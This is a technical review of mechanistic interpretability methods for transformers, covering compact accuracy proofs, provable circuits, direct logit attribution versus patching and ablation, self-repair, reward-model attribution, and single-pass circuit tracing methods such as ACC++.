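An exact zero requires a direction at right angles to everything the head can write, and few directions of interest will meet that condition. On average, a random direction has a twelfth of its squared length inside the head's 64 dimensions. But similar reasoning gives a ceiling for any direction. Normalisation brings the stream to a length of about 27.7, the square root of 768, before the model applies the learned scale and offset. With the learned scale folded into M, the amount that the head writes along a direction u of length 1 is at most

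27.7 × ‖Mᵀu‖

again leaving out constants. An analyst needs to compute this only once per head and direction, and it holds for every prompt. It limits only what the head itself writes, though. A later component could still read the head's output and write along u.

### Writing out every path

In a model without MLP layers or normalisation, an analyst can write out the entire computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow Elhage and colleagues in doing this for a model with one layer and one head. The logits at the last token are

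logits = e_last U + Σ_j a_j e_j V O U

where e_j encodes token j and its position, V and O are the head's value and output matrices, and U is the model's output matrix. The first term is the direct path, which goes around the head, and the sum is the path through it. Multiplying the token encodings by V, O and U gives a table of how much attending to each token would raise or lower every logit.

In a model with two layers of 12 heads each, the second layer receives both the original encodings and the first layer's output. If the analyst holds the attention weights fixed, the logits are a sum of 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through a head in each layer. The product of two heads' value-output matrices shows what the first head could pass on through the second.

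The expansion is exact, but the number of paths grows quickly. Twelve layers of 12 heads would have 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, even without MLP layers. Patching an early head can also change where later heads attend, which the sum with fixed attention weights doesn't capture. So the full expansion is mainly useful for models with one or two layers.

### Proving how accurate a model is

Gross and colleagues used the expansion to prove how accurate very small transformers are. Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer, one head and a stream of 32 numbers. They trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

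The weights show how the models pick out the largest number. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, and hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, where the model makes its prediction. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, and 42 gets about 12 times as much as 40. The attention head then copies the numbers it attends to towards the output.

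Each proof consists of a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, for any model with this architecture. Running the program on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy.

The simplest program tries all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter one uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If the model is right on a set of simpler sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on sequences that mix more numbers. Even shorter programs group these cases and assume the worst within each group, or replace the matrix of attention scores with a simple approximation and bound the error.

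| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Group the cases and assume the worst in each group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |

Understanding how the model works thus made the proof about four million times shorter, while lowering the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further brought much less benefit, and the results depended heavily on mathematical technique. Without one trick for bounding sums, the guaranteed accuracy dropped from 70.2% to 34.9%, and some of the cruder methods guaranteed less than 0.001%.

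Gross and colleagues compare these proofs to ablation. Ablation replaces the parts of the model that an explanation leaves out with zeros or averages, while a proof assumes those parts take the values that do the most damage. A proven minimum accuracy of 95.3% therefore also holds for all less damaging values, which is a stronger causal claim than any list of individual patches could support.

Worst-case assumptions can make a bound very loose when errors combine. A simple approximation of the full matrix of attention scores has a small error. But when Gross and colleagues instead approximated the matrices that make it up and assumed the errors combined as badly as possible, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Their models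 had no MLP layers or normalisation, and a deeper network has more places where errors can combine.

This problem also arises in *BlockCert* (2025), which works with real language models up to Llama-3.2-3B. *BlockCert* extracts substitutes for a transformer's blocks and includes a theorem, written in the proof-checking language Lean, on how errors pass from one block to the next. The error after a block is at most the incoming error, multiplied by the most the block can amplify it, plus any new error added at that block. Tight bounds on each block can therefore give a very loose bound on the whole model. If each of 12 blocks could double the incoming error and added 0.01, the bound after the last block would be about 41, roughly 4,000 times the error added by a single block.

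### Circuits with provable guarantees

Proofs can also show that a circuit matches the full model. A circuit that matches on a sample of inputs might fail on inputs very close to them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) therefore requires the outputs of circuit and model to stay within a set tolerance for every input in a small region around each example. A second guarantee requires the match to hold for all values that the parts outside the circuit could take on inputs from a region, not just when those parts are set to zero or to their averages.

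To check the first guarantee, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then computes guaranteed bounds on the difference between the model's outputs and the circuit's over a whole range of inputs.

In tests on small image classifiers for four datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found in the usual way, by testing samples, matched the model across the whole region, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with the verifier always matched it and were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, they had about 19 filters instead of 16. But each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for a circuit found by testing samples. The choice of ablation value also mattered. Of the circuits found using zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% met the guarantee for all possible values.

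Even if a circuit is guaranteed to match the network on every input, it may not be the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with inputs x1 and x2 that combines six parts by exclusive or (XOR) and always outputs x2. One part computes x2 on its own. Two others compute x1 and x1 XOR x2, and the XOR of their outputs is also x2. The two circuits share no parts, but each matches the network on every input.

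*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and provable circuits still work only on small models, because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve.

### Reading the weights of larger models

For larger models, researchers use the weights to find out what components could do, without proving anything about the model as a whole. However, the weights contain no information about which inputs the model will receive. The model's known equations determine the result of a patch on a given prompt, but a claim about what a head usually does also depends on which prompts are common.

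*Circuit Insights* (2025) shows how this can mislead. It examines features, the units of a replacement model trained to imitate parts of a language model, and uses the weights to work out which tokens should activate each one. For one feature in layer 20, the strongest connections were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of these tokens activated the feature when the model processed them. The feature responded instead to another feature, in layer 18, to which it also had an extremely strong connection.

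In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared decomposing a weight matrix with and without activation data. They approximate the matrix as the product of two mostly zero matrices, so that each intermediate unit connects to only a few inputs and outputs. One version uses only the weights, and the other also uses a sample of activations. At 75% sparsity on a matrix from GPT-2 small, the weights-only version was closer to the original weights, with a relative error of 0.366 compared with 0.415. But the version that used activations predicted text better, because it was more accurate in the directions that activations usually take.

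Another option is to train models whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to zero during training, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. The circuits for simple tasks in Python code were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, needs 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections in total, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could understand it without any data from the task.

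Researchers have used a circuit to predict a model's failure. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. This average should shrink as a list gets longer, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence that the explanation is right, although the researchers had found the circuit by ablation, not by reading the weights alone.

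It isn't clear how far this approach can go. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Most of the nonzero weights are also unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write short descriptions of when individual weights matter, then tested the descriptions by ablating the weights on new text. The descriptions held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

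In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each matrix of ordinary weights into simple pieces, across an entire language model with 67 million parameters. They start from the observation that many weights have no effect on a given input. For example, a weight matrix may read only from directions in which the current activations are zero, or feed into a neuron that stays off. Anyone with the weights and activations can verify such cases without a patch. But to find the pieces, they train on text and repeatedly ablate combinations of pieces, including those that do the most harm.

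Language models might eventually do some of this reading. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model a network's weights as text without letting it run the network, a task the paper compares to reading a program. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication, also tests whether a language model will think of multiplying weight matrices across layers to see which heads feed into which.

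The largest model in any of these studies is Qwen3.5-27B, in which Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix. In GPT-2 small they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, but the small errors added up, so they had to retrain the nonzero values to restore most of the performance. They also combined weights and interventions to study attention in GPT-2 small, using the weights to pick out pairs of query and key units that should interact strongly and then testing the best candidates on real prompts. Ablating one of these query units, in head 9.3, changed some attention weights by as much as 0.775 on a scale from 0 to 1.

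## Direct effects and total effects

Direct logit attribution breaks the logits into one term per component. This breakdown is coarser than the full list of paths but, unlike that list, works at any depth. It needs only one forward pass and the output matrix. It measures what each component adds directly to the logits and leaves out the component's effects on other components.

### One term per component

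Let c_i be what component i adds to the final stream at the last token, and let S be the spread that the model divides this stream by. We can fold the rest of the normalisation into the output matrix and leave out constants. Since the stream is the sum of all the c_i, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is then

logit difference = Σ_i (d · c_i) / S

where d is the output matrix's vector for "Mary" minus its vector for "John". Each term is one component's attribution, which is large if the component's output points in the direction that separates the two names.

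Suppose we delete component i's output from the sum and hold S and all other components at their recorded values. The logit difference then falls by exactly (d · c_i) / S, which is the component's direct effect under zero ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives the same equality for a closely related form of normalisation. The recordings and the output matrix determine the result of the ablation, so nobody has to run it. Attribution can therefore establish that head 9.9 raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" on a given prompt.

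If an intervention replaces c_i with some other value c_i′ instead of zero, the direct effect is

d · (c_i − c_i′) / S

which is a difference between two attributions. It equals the original term only if the replacement adds nothing along d.

The sum doesn't include outputs at earlier tokens. For example, the heads that detect the repeated name write at the second "John", so their direct effect on the name predicted at the last token is zero. An analyst who relied on attribution alone would leave these heads out of the circuit.

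### What normalisation does to the equality

In a real ablation, S changes too, because it depends on the whole stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the result for a head with no components after it. If S′ is the new spread, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it lowers the spread from 10 to 9.8. The first part of the formula is +0.31 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.20. Other components seem to have made up for more than half of the head's contribution, although none of them has changed its output.

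Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text shrank the spread on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zeros shrank the spread on all of them. They suggest that the output of a head with a strong direct effect usually points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter.

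The same formula holds for a logit difference, but the distortion is usually smaller because the quantity being rescaled is smaller. In the example above, rescaling would add only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3. Apart from the effect of constant terms, rescaling also can't change which of two tokens has the higher logit. Whether the divisor counts as part of the direct path is a matter of definition, but attribution exactly equals the direct effect only if the divisor stays fixed.

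### A case with two components

Suppose a model's output is y = a + b, where component a writes 2 and component b reads a and writes −0.5a, so b is −1 and y is 1. If we set a to 0 but hold b at −1, y falls from 1 to −1, so the direct effect of a is 2. If we let b recompute, it writes 0 and y falls only to 0, so the total effect of a is 1.

The direct effect stays at 2 whatever rule b follows, but the total effect doesn't:

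| Rule for b | Recorded b | Output y | Direct effect of a | Total effect of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5a | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| always −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −a | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3a | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The first two rules produce identical recordings, yet removing *a* has twice as large an effect under one as under the other. An analyst with the recordings and the output weights can compute the direct effect, but needs *b*'s rule to find the total effect.

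The direct and total effects of b are equal in every row because no later component could change in response to it. The same is true of the last MLP layer in a transformer if the divisor is fixed.

Unlike attributions, total effects also don't always add up to the output. In the last row, the total effects of a and b are 8 and 6, which sum to 14, but the output is 8. An analyst therefore can't treat total effects as shares of the output.

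### Self-repair

Under the rule b = −0.5a, removing a changes the output less than its attribution suggests. When later components in a language model compensate for an ablation in this way, interpretability researchers call it self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are one example.

McGrath and colleagues measured how later layers compensate for an ablated one in a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit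 of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text and defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit directly and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect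 on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Much of the rest came from small sets of neurons that had been counteracting the head's output and did so less after the ablation. Different sets did this on different prompts, so no fixed correction would convert a head's direct effect into its total effect.

On the sentences about Mary and John, it is clearer which components compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablating the name movers to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the correct name's logit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation and saw the logit difference fall only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they froze those backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups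 were responsible for part of the repair. When they held normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling can't be the main explanation here.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such components go on doing what they always do rather than responding to damage. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the signal for judging a statement true or false. They varied this signal in steps, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer, and measured how much each later unit contributed to the judgement. For 68 of the 81 units they tested, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line, whereas the contribution of a unit that responds only to damage should stay flat and then jump. Of these 68 units, 52 opposed the signal, like the rule b = −0.5a,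 and 16 reinforced it, like b = 3a. The lines also predicted the results at held-out intermediate steps. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

If they are right, an ablation reveals an existing dependence, and the weights should contain traces of it. Ahmad and colleagues found that a unit's line was steeper when its input weights aligned more closely with what the signal neuron writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But this alignment predicts only the size of the slope, not its sign, and the sign determines whether the total effect is larger or smaller than the direct one.

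The evidence for their account is weaker on the sentences about Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. This fits Gong and colleagues' measurement that the backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation. But the other three heads didn't follow the line, and there could still be backups that contribute nothing until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and even the effect of ablating it alone. Finding it requires removing several components together, so interventions on single components can miss it just as attribution can.

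### A head that gets credit on any text

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) presents prompts on which attribution is misleading in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. One prompt is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and attribution assigns much of this difference to head 0.2, in the first layer. The experimenters replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length 300 times, and the head's attribution did not change.

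If a head favours "bottom" just as strongly on text about something else, it can't explain why the model predicted that word here. Setting the head's output to zero with everything else frozen would still lower the logit difference, because the output points towards "bottom". But this direct effect is relative to an output of zero, which the head may never produce on real text. Relative to its output on other text, its direct effect is close to zero.

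The paper connects the problem to erasure, in which later components remove what an earlier one wrote. The total effect can then also be small, as under the rule b = −a. Comparing a head's attribution on two prompts would reveal an output that never varies, but not erasure.

### Attribution and patching in reward models

A reward model gives a single score to a whole answer, and developers use the scores to train a language model towards answers that people prefer. The reward model's last step multiplies the final stream by one vector instead of a matrix, so each component's attribution is a single number. Nadaf (2026) compared these attributions with patching in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, as part of *reward-lens*, a software library for studying such models. Both models have 32 layers, each with one attention and one MLP component, so there are 64 components to compare in each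 model.

For each of three qualities, Nadaf took one pair of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. Nadaf then patched the run on the preferred answer, replacing each layer's output in turn with that layer's output on the other answer. Nadaf compared attribution with patching using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two methods rank the 64 layers in the same order of importance and −1 if they rank them in reverse order.

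| Pair of answers | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution took about 10 seconds per pair and patching about 30 minutes, but in these results attribution did not predict patching effects. On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last MLP layer had the largest attribution, 5.60, but late MLP layers had almost no effect when patched. The first MLP layer had the largest patching effect, 30.31.

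Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP layer is removed. This can't be right for the last MLP layer, because after it the model only normalises the stream and multiplies it by the reward vector, so no later component can compensate. Normalisation could in principle offset the change, but only by rescaling everything else by just the right amount. The disagreement more likely comes from how the two numbers were obtained.

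One possible explanation is the choice between raw contributions and contrasts. The library returns each layer's contribution to the score of each answer and the difference between those contributions. The patching effect depends on the difference. For example, if the last MLP layer contributed 5.60 to the preferred answer and 5.50 to the other, its patching effect would be about 0.10, even without redundancy. Ranking the layers by raw contribution would then put this layer first, even though it barely distinguishes the two answers.

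Token alignment also affects the patching results. The two answers usually differ in length, and the library copies activations position by position until the shorter one ends. The model computes its score from the final token. If the preferred answer is longer, the patch never reaches that token, so patching the last MLP layer has an effect of exactly zero, whatever the layer contributes. If the preferred answer is shorter, its final token receives an activation from the middle of the other answer. In the early layers, copying by position mixes up the words of the two texts. This may be why patching the first MLP layer moved the score by 30.31, nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and dispreferred answers on helpfulness in Skywork.

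The attributions also leave out the final normalisation, which the model applies when it computes the score. This omission can change the order of the terms, because normalisation not only divides every term by the same number but also applies a learned scale that differs between dimensions of the stream. For ArmoRM, the attributions also describe a slightly different score from the one the model gives, because they use the plain average of the 19 reward vectors, whereas the model weights its 19 objectives according to the prompt.

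Even without these problems, we would have no reason to expect a high correlation across all 64 layers. Attribution measures direct effects at the final token, while the patches measure total effects through every token they overwrite. Early layers affect the output mostly through later layers, so they should rank higher by total effect than by direct effect. The six correlations are good evidence against substituting attribution for this kind of patching, although each comes from a single pair of answers. They provide little evidence about redundancy. A more informative test would patch the last MLP layer at the final token only and compare the result with the difference in attribution. With the correct learned scale, the two should agree except for the change in the divisor, and a larger gap would point to a measurement error.

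Attributions agreed much better with the effects of interventions in a study that used contrasts and intervened only at the final token. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and measured how its preference between two answer words changed with the number of each symbol. They scored each head by how much its attribution changed between the two counts, then summed these scores for 500 sets of heads in each of four orderings of the symbols. The sums correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the same heads, and at 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching them.

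These correlations aren't directly comparable with Nadaf's. Li and colleagues tested sets of heads instead of single layers, and they intervened only at the final token, which excluded any effect that travels through other tokens. They also prove that attribution predicts ablation and patching to within an error made up of whatever attribution leaves out, such as normalisation and the responses of later components. An analyst would have to measure or bound this error separately before relying on the prediction.

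### When the direct effect is the better estimand

So far, total effects have served as the standard and attribution as an approximation to them. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that the reverse is better for some questions. They gave language models examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", from which the model should infer that the question mark means addition. One example in each prompt followed a different operator. Accuracy dropped even when seven of the eight examples were right, and in Qwen3-4B, 81% of the answers that changed from right to wrong followed the operator in the bad example.

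Jiao and colleagues wanted to find the heads that handle this conflict badly, which they expected to be in the late layers. Patching is poorly suited to this. If an early head carries information about the bad example, replacing its output with the one from a clean prompt removes the conflict before it reaches the late heads. The answer improves, so patching marks the early head as important even though it had no part in weighing the two operators. Jiao and colleagues regard such cases as false positives, so they used attribution, which measures what each head contributes given the conflicting evidence it received.

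In the toy example with b = 3a, patching ranks a first, with a total effect of 8, but b writes 6 of the 8 units in the output. If the question is which component produces the answer from its inputs, attribution correctly identifies b.

However, an early head that passes on the bad example is a false positive only for that question. It is a correct result for someone who wants to know where a repair would change the answer. The argument also supports direct effects over total effects more than it supports attribution over intervention. If an experimenter patched a late head and froze everything after it, including the divisor, the result would equal the difference in attribution, so attribution only makes that experiment unnecessary.

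Jiao and colleagues accept that attribution doesn't guarantee causal influence, and they ablated the heads it picked out. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing five of these heads raised accuracy on the conflicting prompts by 10.3% in relative terms, while removing five random heads lowered it by 0.9%. In three larger models, the gains from removing five to ten heads ranged from 0.9% to 4.3%, and several were no larger than their margins of error. These ablations measure total effects, so a small gain doesn't show that the attributions were wrong. A head can push the answer towards the wrong operator while later components cancel most of that effect.

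## Tracing a circuit from one forward pass

Direct logit attribution misses the heads that detect the repeated name, because they write at the second "John" instead of the last token. An analyst has to work backwards from the output to find such heads in the same forward pass. The name movers attend to "Mary", so some earlier component must have written the information that made them attend there, and that component had inputs of its own. Several methods trace circuits this way without patching. They use different criteria for which inputs matter at each step, so they support different causal claims.

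### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, represent a forward pass as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one token, after an attention layer or an MLP layer, and each edge is one of the vectors that the model adds together to produce that node. They score an edge by how close its vector z is to the whole sum y:

proximity = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

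importance = proximity / total proximity of all the vectors in the sum

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. The trace starts at the final stream of the last token. It keeps every edge whose importance exceeds a threshold (0.03 in the comparisons on GPT-2 small), moves to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats until it reaches the token encodings.

A component's closeness to the sum can differ sharply from its causal effect. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, component a writes (40, 0), component b writes (0, 1), and the logit difference equals the second number. The sum is (40, 1), with length 41. Component a has proximity 41 − 1 = 40 and b has proximity 41 − 40 = 1, so their importances are 0.976 and 0.024. At a threshold of 0.03, the trace keeps a and drops b. Yet deleting a would leave the logit difference unchanged, while deleting b would reduce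 it to zero.

The score doesn't depend on which answer we want to explain, so the same graph has to account for the logit of "Mary", the logit of "John" and every other logit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also points out that the scores for input tokens are never negative, so they can't show that a token counted against the answer. The score also misses the effect of opposing components. If two components write 8 and −3 along the same line, the sum is 5 and the second component gets an importance of zero, although deleting it would raise the sum by 3.

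Each attention edge corresponds to one head and one source token. Its vector is what the head copies from that token, multiplied by the recorded attention weight. Ferrando and Voita treat these weights as constants. Their method can therefore score an S-inhibition head for the size of what it writes at the last token, but not for its main effect in the circuit, which is to change where the name movers attend.

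Even so, the heads that appeared most often in the graphs for sentences about Mary and John were largely those that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Several other heads also appeared in almost every graph. Ferrando and Voita then traced sentences with three different names, none repeated, and compared how often each head appeared in the two sets. The extra heads appeared equally often in both, so they weren't specific to the task. The heads that attend to the previous token weren't specific to it either, although they belong to the circuit found by patching.

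### How ACC++ explains where a head attends

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain the attention weights, which the information flow routes method does not explain. Its method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), takes a head and a pair of tokens, such as head 9.9 attending from the last token to "Mary". It then looks for a small set of earlier contributions without which the head would not have attended there.

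1. Split the head's query-key matrix, the product of its query and key matrices, by singular value decomposition. This rewrites the matrix as a sum of simpler ones, 64 for a head in GPT-2 small. Each has a direction u_k that the head reads at the current token, a direction v_k that it reads at the other token, and a strength σ_k.
2. Split the stream at the current token into the outputs o_c of all earlier components.
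3. Write the head's score for source token s, before the softmax, as a sum over every pair of a component c and a direction k:

   score(s) = Σ_c Σ_k (o_c · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s)

   where x_s is the stream at token s. For head 9.9 there are 118 earlier components, counting the token and position encoding as one, and so 7,552 pairs.
4. Rank the pairs by their contribution to the attention weight. The ranking uses integrated gradients, which in this case adds up the slope of the softmax as all the scores grow from zero to their recorded values.
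5. Remove the highest-ranked pair, recompute the softmax, and continue until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The formula leaves out constant bias terms and normalises with the recorded divisor. The same procedure works for pairs that write to the source tokens, but it then removes a pair from all source tokens at once, because those tokens compete for the head's attention.

Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. At the last token of the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, the threshold is about 0.18. They chose 2.5 because the distribution of attention weights in their models bends near that value, and they consider the lack of a more principled rule a limitation.

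A head with two source tokens and three pairs is enough to show the procedure. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is 0.6.

| Pair | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition head, direction 1 | 0 | −3 |
| MLP layer, direction 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Another head, direction 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | −1 |

The head gives "Mary" 98% of its attention. With two tokens, the ranking depends only on how much each pair favours "Mary" over "John", so the S-inhibition head comes first. Removing its pair brings the totals to 3 for "Mary" and 2 for "John", and attention to "Mary" falls to 73%. Removing the pair in the third row makes both totals 2 and the attention 50%, so the procedure stops. It never removes the MLP layer's pair, which contributes most to the score for "Mary" but raises the score for "John" just as much.

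To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each head among them, it finds the pairs responsible for that head's attention, then does the same for the earlier heads in those pairs. It doesn't trace back through MLP layers. The circuit's edges also explain only where a head attends, not where the information it copies came from.

### Earlier versions of the method

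Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, already split attention scores by singular value decomposition. They treated the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less as noise. This typically left 20 or fewer of the 64 directions, and often two or three. But one token's score doesn't reflect competition from the other tokens, so their rule could select a direction that raises every score equally, as the MLP layer's direction does in the example.

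*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced ACC, which takes competition into account through a measure called relative attention. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* (Franco and Crovella) defines it as the score for one token minus the average score for the others, which in the example is 3 − (−1) = 4. Relative attention is easy to divide among components because it is linear, but it isn't the attention weight itself. ACC chose directions first and then components, taking enough of each to add up to the whole relative attention.

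ACC++ chooses components and directions together, and stops as soon as the real attention weight is low enough. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the average graph from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 nodes and 154 edges, and the smaller graphs agreed with published circuits about as well. Most of the signals it finds (what one component writes for a particular head to read) use a single direction, although the share ranges from 46% for Gemma-2 2B on the indirect-object task to 82% in the best cases. A smaller graph is easier to read but isn't necessarily more accurate. Its size depends partly on the threshold, since a higher threshold lets the procedure stop sooner.

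### What the removal test establishes

The decomposition in step 3 is an identity. For a recorded run, the pairs and the constant terms add up to exactly the score the head computed, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

Step 5 recomputes the head's attention locally, with the divisor and everything else at their recorded values. The result is also exact, because the weights supply the head's equation. If an experimenter subtracted the same pairs from what head 9.9 reads at the last token and held the divisor fixed, the head's attention would fall by exactly the calculated amount. Franco and Crovella describe the relationship between signals and attention patterns as provably causal, which is correct for this quantity.

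"No patching" is true in the sense that no altered value travels through the rest of the network, and the analyst needs only one forward pass on one prompt. The method still involves an intervention. Franco and colleagues define the removal with the do-operator and compute its effect on one head's attention. They can skip the experiment because they know the equation, as with direct effects on the logits.

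The removal test has narrower implications than the word "circuit" suggests. First, the selected set needn't be the only one that passes. If four pairs contributed equally and removing any two were enough, the choice between them would be arbitrary. Franco and colleagues also rank the pairs once, at the start, so the set may not be the smallest. (They tried ranking again after each removal, but got poorer circuits.)

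The test also measures only the earlier component's direct effect on the head's attention, so it leaves out any response from components between them.

Even if every edge in a chain passes the test, the path as a whole may not matter. Suppose removing a signal from head A stops head B from attending to the second "John", and removing a signal from head B stops head C from attending to "Mary". Removing A's signal might still not affect C, because head B might write nearly the same thing when it attends elsewhere.

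Finally, we can't tell whether the model's answer would change without running the rest of the network. A head that stops attending to "Mary" might copy something equally useful from another token, or a backup name mover might take over.

### Evidence from known circuits and ablations

Researchers can check a traced circuit by comparing it with one found by patching. Franco and Crovella traced 256 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small and kept the most frequent edges. Of the heads that remained, 52% were in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit's heads. About 18% of randomly selected heads would be in the circuit, since it has 26 of the model's 144 heads. But the trace started from the three name movers, so part of the overlap was there from the start.

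Chen and colleagues tested connections between heads instead of individual heads. Their method, UNPACK, also works backwards from one forward pass, but passes credit through MLP layers and through a head's queries, keys and values. They looked for three kinds of connection that Wang and colleagues had described, and in each case the expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of the traces. S-inhibition heads were the strongest input to the name movers' queries on typical prompts, but only the tenth strongest input to their keys. This matches the patching results, in which S-inhibition heads act through the queries. The agreement is good evidence that the trace reflects how the heads interact, but the amounts of credit are partly a matter of convention, because UNPACK gives queries, keys and values a third each, whatever their real effects.

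Agreement with a known circuit can't validate a trace of a behaviour that nobody has studied, so ablations are more useful. Franco and Crovella subtracted the signals on their traced edges during a run, either from an earlier head's output or only from one later head's input. Removing a signal nearly always reduced the logit difference, and doubling it usually had the opposite effect. The edits changed the stream very little, with a cosine similarity before and after generally above 0.999 for edits to one head's input, so they are unlikely to have simply disrupted the model.

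They compared these edits with edits along other directions of the same head, which had weaker effects. But the noise rule had already rejected those other directions, so the comparison shows only that the selected directions matter more than ones classified as noise. Franco and colleagues repeated this kind of ablation with ACC++ signals and again found much larger effects on the indirect-object task than with random signals.

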